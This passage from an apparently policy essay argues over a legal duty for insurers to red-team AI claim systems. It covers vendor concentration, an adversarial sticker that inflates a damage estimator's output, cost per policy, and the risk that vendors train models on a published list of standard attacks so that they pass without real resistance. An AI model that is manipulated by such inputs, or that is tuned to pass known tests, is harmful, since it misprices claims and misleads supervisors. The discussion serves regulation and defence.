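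The case for a legal duty is also stronger where many insurers use the same vendor. Imsirovic warned that a single weakness could affect many companies at once, while each sees only its own dependence on the vendor. Suppose thirty insurers license Tarn's damage estimator, and one of them discovers a sticker that adds £2,000 to an estimate. That insurer has little reason to tell its competitors, but a supervisor that received its report could warn the other twenty-nine. A legal duty would also give small insurers a stronger argument when they ask a vendor for access.

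One objection to requiring red teaming is that it can cost small insurers more per policy. If an exercise costs £60,000, an insurer with two million policies pays 3p per policy, while one with 20,000 pays £3. Another objection is that red teaming has no settled definition, so an insurer that only had to show a low attack success rate could choose a weak attacker.

A compulsory exercise could also turn into a fixed checklist. Examiners have to compare many insurers, so a supervisor might publish fifty standard attacks and a pass mark. Vendors would train their models on those fifty, and after a few years nearly every insurer would pass. The required red teaming would have become a test against known attacks, and the earlier experiments showed that passing such a test is little evidence of resistance to new ones. The NAIC's draft already includes a checklist version of its questions about an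 insurer's AI programme, although that checklist contains no attacks.

A rule could avoid some of this by requiring a search for new failures instead of a pass mark. The insurer would report who did the testing, what access they had, which attacks were new since the last exercise, and what it fixed. Supervisors might lack the expertise to recognise a half-hearted search. For that reason, and because of the cost, it seems sensible to begin with systems that can pay or refuse claims without a person's approval. An assistant that only drafts letters for a handler to check could stay under the general duty to test.
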